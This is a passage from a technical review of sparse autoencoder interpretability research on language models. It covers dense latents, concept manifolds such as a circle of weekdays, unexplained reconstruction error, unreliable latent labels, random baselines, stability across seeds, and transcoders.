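|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, text throughout |
| Meaningful word | whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | early layers |
| Context-binding | which of the text's main ideas is current | middle layers |
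| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | dense only in the final layer |
| Nullspace | for some of them, how certain the prediction is | last layers |

Another pair of dense latents reconstructs the direction in which activations vary most, but has no evident meaning. Dense latents thus shift with depth from representing the text's structure to representing its content and then the model's output. The space they span is fairly stable within layers 0–4 and within layers 10–22, but it differs between these two ranges and changes again near the last layers.

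Most of these functions are easy to state in English, but reading the most strongly activating texts would not have revealed all of them. The nullspace latents lie in a part of the activation that has little direct effect on which token the model predicts, and their activating texts are hard to interpret. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair, the model's predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they froze the step that rescales activations before the output, so this pair seems to adjust the model's confidence through that rescaling.

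Context-binding latents are the least familiar kind, and their meaning seems to change between texts. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test such pairs, Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent while the model continued a text, then asked a judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 most successful pairs, the judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts. These latents may work like registers that hold whichever idea is current, but Sun and colleagues can't rule out that they track a general property that is hard to describe. Although a programmer would recognise such a latent as a variable, it fails the strict test of readability because no fixed topic predicts when it is active.

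More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained. Some may be mixtures of sparse features, and others may span the right space without individually matching the model's own units.

### Days of the week on a circle

A unit can also need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, and the months likewise. In an idealised version, day $d$, counting from Monday as 0, has the coordinates

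$$\big(\cos(2\pi d/7),\; \sin(2\pi d/7)\big).$$

On a circle of weekdays, adding two days means rotating by about 103°. Neither coordinate is a concept by itself, since the first is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. The paper reports that models use these circles on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". GPT-2 also has the circles but can hardly do the task, so the shape alone doesn't show that a model computes with it.

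If a concept such as hue spans a whole circle of radius 1, an SAE could use two pairs of opposite latents, which reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active at once. It could also place many latents around the circle and activate only the nearest. The average squared error is then 0.18 with 4 latents, 0.05 with 8 and 0.013 with 16. An L1 penalty favours the second solution once there are enough latents, because its total activation is about 1, compared with an average of 1.27 for the two pairs. Its latents would have clear labels such as "orange" and "turquoise", but a reader could not tell from the labels that hue is a single variable.

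Covering a circle this way also uses latents that could represent rarer features. Going from 8 to 16 latents lowers the error by about 0.037 whenever a hue is present. If the eight added latents each represented a different rare feature of strength 1 instead, each would remove an error of 1 whenever its feature occurred. Using them on the circle still reduces average error more if hue is more than about 200 times as common as each rare feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) raises the possibility that SAEs lose rarer features in this way.

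### Capture, shattering and dilution

Researchers call such curved, low-dimensional shapes manifolds. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish several ways in which an SAE can represent one. In global capture, a small fixed group $S$ of latents reconstructs every point $x$ on the manifold to within a small error $\varepsilon$:

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

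In global capture, a small group of latents represents the whole manifold, as two pairs of opposite latents do for a circle. In local capture, or tiling, each latent covers only one region. Bhalla and colleagues call it shattering when different regions activate almost entirely different latents. In dilution, an SAE mixes the global and local solutions. Different regions activate heavily overlapping sets of latents, but no small group can represent the whole manifold.

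They first built artificial activations from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, with four shapes present at a time. TopK SAEs captured the shapes best at an intermediate $k$, while a lower $k$ broke them up and a higher $k$ diluted them. So whether a dictionary presents a shape as one thing depends partly on the researcher's choice of $k$.

Bhalla and colleagues took real activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts that vary one quantity, such as "They are 40 years old" with different ages. They trained five types of SAE and, for each manifold, added latents one at a time in order of how much they improved the reconstruction. The reconstruction stopped improving only after many more latents than the manifold has dimensions, which is the pattern expected from dilution.

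When a sparse dictionary breaks up a continuous structure, the pieces are often easy to name. To represent calendar years, most SAEs had some latents for the final digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. Each latent for days of the week covered a region of the space, and the boundaries reflected the geometry that type of SAE assumes. Individual latents matched poorly across SAEs, but the coordinates that each SAE's latents together assigned to points on a given manifold agreed closely. This suggests that the manifold's shape is a property of the activations, while its division into latents depends on the dictionary.

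Researchers can try to put the pieces back together afterwards. Comparing the latents' directions doesn't work well, because latents for distant parts of one manifold may point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets, to the pattern of active and inactive latents:

$$\log p(a) = c + \sum_{i} b_i\, a_i + \sum_{\text{pairs } i,\,j} C_{ij}\, a_i\, a_j .$$

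Here $p(a)$ is the probability of a pattern $a$, in which $a_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if not, and the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. $b_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active, and $C_{ij}$ measures the direct connection between two latents after allowing for all the others. A large positive $C_{ij}$ means that two latents are active together, as in global capture, while a large negative value means that they exclude each other, as latents for Monday and Tuesday would. Either is a reason to group them. On latents for colours, days and temperature, $C_{ij}$ and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the three groups most clearly.

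Without a list of target concepts, the method found groups of latents for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one that nobody had described before, a scale of uncertainty in scientific writing that covers measurement error and imprecision. This new group was readable, although the search could in principle have found an unfamiliar concept. But a person had to recognise a group as meaningful before it counted as a discovery, so an unreadable group could easily have been missed. Bhalla and colleagues consider the method a workaround, because latents with several roles blur the groups.

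Another approach looks for curved shapes from the start. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) uses latents that are quadratic functions of the activation. One of its autoencoders had no sparsity penalty, yet its first latent responded to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her", and 99% of its activations were close to zero. A readable and rarely active unit can therefore appear without the penalty, although this is only one example. The paper's most attractive shapes were selected over about an hour. Among the first four latents, shown without selection, one joined two unrelated groups of words, with "global" on one side and "believe" on the other.

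### A ring or seven points

A smooth curve through seven points includes positions between them that the model may not use. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) fitted a ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. They then moved layer 2 activations around the ring in equal steps. The model's later activations and output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The same movement in layer 28, close to the output, produced smoother changes.

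Points on the ring between Tuesday and Wednesday don't seem to represent the time of day. When Gupta and colleagues added clock times to the prompts, the activations moved at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large push in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

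The gaps did not represent uncertainty between days either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre. In web text, the preceding words mostly shifted all seven days together rather than rotating them into the gaps.

If this is right, seven latents, each named after a day, may be fairly close to how the model represents the week, although separate labels leave out the days' circular order. Splitting up the week, the best-known example of structure that SAEs break up, would then do limited harm. The result may not carry over to continuous quantities such as colour or temperature, because there are only seven days. Bhalla and colleagues saw smooth changes when they moved between days in layer 19 of the same model, so the result may depend on the layer and the prompt. Gupta and colleagues add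 that weekday words in the output account for much, but not all, of the staircase pattern.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Structure that single latents obscure has often turned out to be familiar once researchers assumed the right shape, such as a line for age, a circle for weekdays, a distance for position in a paragraph, or a count for sentence length. These findings reflect a selection effect, because researchers usually started from a human concept and varied it in prompts, which can't reveal a concept they don't already have. The part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct is less subject to this problem, because researchers can measure it without choosing a concept.

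Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of this error a linear function of the original activation can predict. They fitted a matrix $B$ so that

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r,$$

with the remainder $r$ as small as possible. Across SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the linear part $Bx$ accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and about half is typical. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction, with linear predictions accounting for 70–95% of the variance in most layers.

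The linearly predictable part of the error probably includes many ordinary features. If a dictionary has no latent for taste, that component ends up in the error, and a linear function can often recover it from the activation. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, found evidence for this by training SAEs only on medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than general-purpose ones, and a linear function could predict less of their remaining error. They had latents with labels such as "taste sensations" and "infectious mononucleosis". General dictionaries therefore miss some specialised human knowledge because it is too rare in their training text to get a latent.

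The remainder $r$ is harder to explain. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, its size stayed about constant as dictionaries grew with L0 fixed. Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear part of the error and another on the remainder. The second left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the first, and its labels predicted activations about five percentage points less well. The remainder was only slightly less readable by this measure, but that isn't strong evidence that it contains human concepts, because Heap and colleagues obtained good scores even from random networks.

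Curvature may explain some of the error. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used 844 public SAEs to measure how quickly the error falls with dictionary size in each layer of two Gemma models. In the larger model, the curvature of the activations alone accounted for 93% of the differences between layers. Curvature and the number of dimensions tend to rise together in real layers, so they also trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes where the two varied independently. More dimensions slowed the improvement from larger dictionaries, while more curvature left a larger error at the largest size. The SAEs reconstructed flat shapes almost perfectly. People can name the colours on a colour wheel, which is also curved, so this kind of error doesn't show whether people could name what lies on the curve.

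A few tokens with extreme activations can also dominate the total reconstruction error. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) describes tokens whose activations are ten to a hundred times larger than those of any other token. Fewer than one token in a thousand is like this, but in layers 6–15 of Qwen3-8B these tokens account for essentially all of the reconstruction error. In the other models, leaving them out changed the explained share by less than 0.03. A large error may therefore come from specialist concepts missing from the dictionary, curved shapes in the activations or a handful of extreme tokens, none of which requires the model to use concepts alien to humans. Some of the remaining error could still reflect such concepts, but the size of the error is not evidence that it does.

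### The strong feature hypothesis

Unfamiliar units need not be dense or curved. One criticism from within the field is that researchers often conflate two hypotheses. The weak feature hypothesis says that models represent some things as directions, and SAEs have provided a good deal of evidence for it. The strong feature hypothesis says that a model's whole computation works on such directions, so a long enough list of them would completely describe that computation. Engels and colleagues also cite the view that current evidence supports only the weak hypothesis.

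A separate assumption is that people can understand each direction on its own. This could be false even if the strong hypothesis were true, because a model could consist entirely of discrete directions that match no human concept. Suppose a model repeats an internal step several times and keeps count along one direction. A dictionary might find this direction easily, but the count corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so the texts on which the latent is active might have nothing obvious in common. Someone would need to know the procedure to explain the latent.

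The strong hypothesis could also fail because some knowledge has no unit of its own for a dictionary of any shape to find. AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it searched through many continuations, and the reason need not appear anywhere in its activations. A network could also follow the rule for moving a knight through many small mechanisms without representing the rule itself.

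A direction's meaning may also depend on the computation it is used in. In small Pythia models, some latents seem to encode whether a noun is singular or plural when the model processes relative clauses, although their top-activating texts suggest something more specific. A label based on those texts would leave out this role.

These arguments establish possibilities, and the counter is a hypothetical example. They are a reason not to treat a catalogue of labelled latents as a complete account of a model, but not a reason to stop using SAEs to find particular representations. The dense latents come closest to real examples. Researchers removed one pair and learned from the change in predictions that it adjusts the model's confidence, and they identified the possible registers by steering the model's continuations. A labelling model that saw only the activating texts would probably have given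 both kinds of latent vague descriptions and low scores.

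## What labels and interpretability scores can establish

A latent with a low score can still have real structure, as some of the dense latents suggest, but labelling can also make a latent look more readable than it is. The model that writes the label is trained on human text and must produce one short English phrase. If a latent responds to two unrelated things, or to something people have no word for, the label will tend to name the nearest familiar concept.

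### From a set of examples to a phrase

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, point out that researchers interpret a latent through the examples that activate it, so in practice a label describes a set of examples rather than a direction. They treat both human concepts and latents as sets of inputs and ask how well the sets match. The answer depends on whether one starts with the concept or the latent. In their example, three latents are active on every tiger, but one is also active on cars. Someone who starts with the concept "tiger" and looks for a latent may settle on that one and never notice the cars, while someone who starts with the latent will find both. On this view, a latent has several meanings only relative to a vocabulary, and this one would be readable if English had a word for "tiger or car".

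Selection makes latents look more readable, because papers mostly discuss those with good labels. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that edit a text to activate a chosen latent, uses 205 latents that its makers picked by hand. They discarded latents active more than 2% of the time or less than 0.001%, since the results for these could be hard to interpret. They also added a few whose activation strengths had a two-peaked distribution, which other researchers had described as especially high-quality. These choices are sensible for a benchmark, but they leave few latents that are hard to describe.

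Scores are lower when whole dictionaries are labelled. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) labelled every latent in two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M. The average detection score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62, and only a quarter scored above 0.8. Most labels therefore carry some information, but a large minority carry little.

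The choice of training activations can also change the scores. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on random samples of activations with SAEs trained on samples chosen to lie far apart. The SAEs trained on spread-out samples had higher auto-interpretation scores in 79% of matched comparisons, although their reconstructions were generally worse. Each comparison used the same language model, so the higher scores came from how the researchers sampled its activations.

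### The BERT illusion

Researchers met a version of this problem before SAEs were in use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences by how strongly they activated a neuron in BERT, an early Google language model. Any one of three corpora would have supported a confident label for neuron 221 in the last layer, but each label would have been different. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and mostly began with a date, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

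Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets of sentences that lay furthest along a random direction, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. The neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four corpora.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose a mostly geometric explanation. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. Each corpus occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction form a different group in each corpus. The patterns are real and reflect something BERT learned about which sentences are alike, but they give no reason to think that the neuron, or the random direction, is a unit BERT uses.

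SAE latents are active on far fewer texts than neurons are, which should weaken the illusion but does not remove it. Dorrell's latent that responds to islands in web text and to indentation in code is an example of the illusion.

### Weak activations

Labels based on the strongest examples can also mislead within one corpus. In a variant of their intruder test, Paulo and Belrose used five snippets that all activated the same latent. Four came from the same tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths, and the intruder came from a different tenth. If the latent stood for something that is either present or absent, strength would not matter and the judge would find the intruder 20% of the time, by chance. If it stood for a matter of degree, the judge could easily tell strong snippets from weak ones, whichever was the intruder.

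The results fit neither case. With one strong snippet among four weak ones, the judge was right about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the weak snippets had so little in common that one of them usually looked like the odd one out. If so, a label that fits the strongest texts well may describe most of the text that activates the latent poorly.

### A test with known features

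Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't directly check whether good scores go with correct latents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, started with artificial activations, for which the list exists. They drew 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i ,$$

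where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings were correct. For each true feature, the researchers then looked for the latent with the most similar direction.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had latents with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find the features. The other SAEs had learned different dictionaries that reconstructed the data reasonably well.

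In a more realistic version, the most common features could be about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because a strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. They don't expect the advantage to carry over to language models, where TopK did no better than the other types against the random baselines described below. The artificial features were also independent of each other, unlike those of any real model. The test was hard because it packed 32 times as many features as dimensions into the space. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smaller artificial examples, which were less densely packed, SAEs with the right L0 found every feature.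 So SAEs can recover true features under favourable conditions, but the share of variance explained is a poor guide to whether they have.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well a dictionary scores on real activations when part of it can't learn. They used a trained language model and randomised part of the SAE, whereas Heap and colleagues had randomised the language model.

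| Baseline | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | each latent's direction | when each latent is active |
| Soft-frozen decoder | most of each latent's direction, which must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | the rest of the direction, and when each latent is active |
| Frozen encoder | the weights that determine what activates each latent | activation thresholds and directions |

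The researchers trained these on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, with 500 million tokens each. They measured probing accuracy by trying to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single most relevant latent, where guessing gives 0.5. To test causal editing, they replaced some of the latent activations on a word like "Paris" with those on "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The table gives results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160, in layer 12 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama.

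| Dictionary | Gemma: variance explained | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: variance explained | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

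In the main interpretability comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. GPT-4o-mini wrote and tested labels for 200 random latents from each dictionary. The baselines' readable latents included one for future events and deadlines and another for words that express kindness.

Across all layers and SAE types, fully trained dictionaries were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. But the gaps are small on everything except reconstruction, even though only the fully trained dictionaries are supposed to have learned anything.

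How surprising this is depends on how random the baselines are. The soft-frozen decoder, which gave the closest results, can still learn directions that partly match features. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so a direction of length 1 can have a component of up to 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random starting point is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so each latent can turn to a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a close match is essentially impossible, but their calculation doesn't rule out partial matches. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the possible component to about 0.31. Under that limit, Gemma's scores fell only to 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing, so partial matches are probably not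 the whole explanation.

Labels also depend on when a latent is active, which both decoder baselines are free to learn. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter test of readability, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. A random direction in a trained model's activation space can pick out texts with similar meanings because the model has already placed them together, and the BERT result suggests that this explains even those high-scoring latents.

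The other tests also have weaknesses. Among more than 70,000 latents, one is likely to correlate with sentiment by chance. In the editing test, the researchers train a mask to select which latents to swap, and a well-chosen set might work even if no latent in it is meaningful alone.

If a nearly random dictionary and a fully trained one are about equally likely to get a high score, then a high score is very weak evidence for or against a dictionary having learned the model's features. The experiment does not show that the latents of trained SAEs are artefacts, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training the baselines alongside any new SAE, since a large gap between the SAE's score and the baselines' scores would be better evidence of learning than the SAE's score alone.

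### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If an SAE finds the model's own units, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them too. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set their initial weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted two matched latents as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary had 131,000 latents. Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

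Latents without a counterpart had lower label scores on average, but many were still readable. One dictionary had a latent for "the" and similar words in legal language, and its label scored 0.91. The closest match in the other dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words, with a label score of 0.46. Someone with only the other dictionary would not have known that a readable legal latent was missing.

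Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a latent with a similar direction. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. Removing the unstable latents did little harm to reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, and much less than removing the stable ones. This held even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often.

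The labels for stable and unstable latents also differed. "Substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Readability and stability are therefore somewhat correlated, and the readable latents that recur include ones for phrases as well as single words.

In at least one case, stability across seeds also distinguished a trained model from an untrained one, which label scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable, although their labels could still score highly.

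An unstable latent, one that doesn't reliably reappear across training runs, may still be part of a real structure. In an artificial example, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 features in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs recovered the plane more consistently than the individual directions in it. Similarly, GPT-2's unstable latents spanned largely the same space from run to run.

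### How much a match rate depends on the settings

The 30% figure for Llama depends on the autoencoder's settings as well as the model. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that on Pythia-70M, 64% of latents were stable across three seeds with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$ and about 3% with $k = 256$. Most latents in the last group were almost never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

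More of an SAE's latents match those of another SAE after longer training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of a BatchTopK dictionary's latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, compared with 29% after 50 million. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses a stricter threshold of 0.9 and reports that the share of latents matching across seeds rose during training, reaching about 20% after 200 million activations. Two SAEs that began with identical weights but saw the data in a different order matched on only 30%. Most of the studies above kept the data order fixed, so they may somewhat overstate how many latents match.

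More training doesn't seem to eliminate unstable latents entirely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. Their best single predictor was crowding, the average similarity between a latent's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours. Crowded latents recurred more often, although the researchers had expected isolated latents to be the stable ones because nothing nearby could replace them. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding alone ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency. Mistaken matches between neighbours don't seem to explain this result, because matched latents were active on the same tokens and the next-best matches were not.

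Stability across runs doesn't establish whether a latent is a unit of the model, because every run may share the same bias. SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable kind that Gerasimov and colleagues tested, with under 1% of latents unstable. But this penalty favours combinations such as "red square" whether or not the model uses them, and would do so in every run.

### Same directions, different activations

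Even if two runs learn the same directions, their labels could differ, because labels come from the texts on which each latent is active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well while activating different latents on the same input. In the French legal text example, the strengths $(3, 4, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 5)$ both reconstruct the activation exactly, so two SAEs with the same three directions could activate different latents on that text.

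A condition from the older mathematics of sparse coding, called restricted isometry, rules this out. It requires a small number $\delta$ such that

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse set of strengths $z$, where $D$ is the matrix of directions. The difference between the two solutions above is $z = (3, 4, -5)$. Its squared length is 50, but $Dz$ is zero, so the condition fails for every $\delta$ below 1. When the condition holds, different sparse solutions have to give different reconstructions.

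Checking every combination of latents in a large dictionary is impossible, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations that arise from pairs of inputs in the data. They prove that this is enough to make the activations nearly unique. They also changed the standard TopK SAE, for instance by allowing negative activations so that one latent can cover both halves of a line. Their versions were more stable than the standard one and reconstructed inputs better.

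The proof also requires varied data. Each latent must be the only active latent shared by some pairs of inputs. A latent for "labrador" that is active only alongside "dog" fails this condition, because any two inputs that share "labrador" also share "dog". The guarantee therefore doesn't cover dictionaries with the kind of nested concepts people use. Nelson and colleagues use "identifiability" to mean that repeated runs agree, which they regard as a precondition for finding a model's true concepts, not as proof of having found them.

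### Directions the model is sensitive to

Perturbing a model's activations gives evidence that doesn't depend on labels. Small changes to an activation have little effect on later layers, but beyond a certain size the effect grows quickly. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured how far they could rotate an activation in layer 2 towards a chosen direction, or a mixture of two directions, before the change near the output passed a threshold. If a model is specially tuned to certain directions, it should take a larger rotation towards a mixture of two of them than towards either alone to pass the threshold.

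They describe the model's response to a change $v$ as

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i w_i\, \lvert f_i \cdot v \rvert^{\,p}\Big),$$

where the $f_i$ are candidate directions, $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to each and $F$ is some function. The exponent $p$ measures how special the directions are. After each direction is scaled by its own threshold, an equal mixture of two has to be larger by a factor of $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$. With $p = 2$ the factor is 1, so the model treats the mixture like the pure directions. With $p = 2.3$ it is about 1.05, and as $p$ grows it approaches 1.41.

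| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean exponent |
|---|---|
| Contrastive directions, from matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 |
| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 |
| Principal components | 2.03 |
| Random directions | 2.03 |

Differences between randomly paired activations are the best control because they vary in the same way as real activations but don't correspond to a concept. The SAE latents clearly differ from this control, so the dictionary's directions are not arbitrary with respect to the model's computation. But the effect is small, as a mixture has to be only about 5% larger. The SAE result also comes from the 33 most active latents of a single dictionary, while the contrastive result held in five other models.

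The effect may be small partly because the latents are imperfect. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3–2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. SAE latents could therefore be inexact copies of directions to which the model is more sensitive.

This test goes further than removing a latent and watching the output, because it compares directions with their mixtures, but it still can't distinguish "red square" from "red". In the formula above, a latent that combines red and square, paired with one that combines French and legal text, has exactly the same exponent as "red" paired with "French". A high exponent suggests that a latent lies along one or a few special directions, but doesn't show how many. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that the model may tolerate small changes for reasons other than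 correcting interference between features. In preliminary experiments, they searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Interventions and their controls

Labels come from the texts that activate a latent, so strengthening the latent and reading the output checks the label independently. But almost any large change to a model's activations affects the output somehow. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of latents that affect which persona a language model adopts, also tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to the strength of real latents. At each layer, between 20 and 36 of them had enough effect to pass the study's filter. Some changed the tone of the output, making it "atmospheric" or "melancholic". None of the random directions brought out the model's Assistant persona, as some of the latents did.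 This shows that a large change alone doesn't produce the effect, but it doesn't show how common such latents are, because the researchers had filtered the latents beforehand but not the random directions.

Random directions may also be too easy a control. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) examines attempts to stop models from revealing personal information by intervening on chosen latents. In some cases, a random direction has a larger effect than the chosen latent, possibly because random directions are nearly perpendicular to the region where real activations lie, so pushing along them can disrupt the model's predictions in ways unrelated to personal information. The study therefore adds a control that uses the directions of 20 other latents from the same dictionary, at the same positions and strengths. A latent with an accurate label should have a more specific effect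 than both these directions and random ones.

Large evaluations have found SAEs worse than simple baselines at steering, but there are exceptions. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) steered three models towards medical topics, using either an SAE direction or the average difference between activations on texts with and without the topic. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the average difference didn't help at any strength, while the SAE direction gave a small improvement. In a medical model, both helped, but the SAE direction was about 70% more effective. The study's explanation, which the experiment doesn't test separately, is that the average difference also contains things that occur alongside the topic but play no part in the computation. The models, layers, texts and strengths were the same for both methods, so the better results must come from the direction itself.

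## Transcoders: dictionaries trained on a layer's computation

An SAE learns to rebuild an activation from itself, so it benefits from any regularity in the activations, whether or not the model does anything with it. A transcoder is a dictionary of the same form that learns to predict what a layer does with its input. Researchers mostly train transcoders on MLPs. If $x$ is an MLP's input and $y$ its output, an SAE on the input and a transcoder minimise

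$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x - g(x) \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \lVert y - g(x) \rVert_2^2,$$

where in both cases $g(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$. The only change is the target. The encoder now picks out what in the input matters to the layer, and the decoder supplies what the layer adds in response.

Training a dictionary on a layer's computation should favour features of the model. If an MLP ignores some of the information in its input, an SAE trained on that input can still lower its error by using latents to represent that information, while a transcoder gains much less from doing so. In the Apollo Research example of ten neurons that approximate $x^2$, an SAE trained on the neurons finds by-products of the computation. A transcoder would learn to predict only the sum of the neurons' outputs, which always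 lies along one direction, so all its latents would write in that direction.

Researchers still train transcoders on human text, one token at a time, limit the number of active latents and ask a language model for a short English label. The sparsity limit still favours a single "red square" latent over separate latents for "red" and "square", even if the MLP processes the two separately.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found in early tests on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. Transcoders also make it easier to trace how latents affect each other. The direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is the earlier latent's activation on the current input multiplied by a weight that is the same for every input.

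### Skip transcoders and their readability scores

With $k$ active latents, a transcoder can respond to small changes in its input along at most $k$ directions. An ordinary MLP can respond along many more. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a linear path, or skip connection, that bypasses the latents:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

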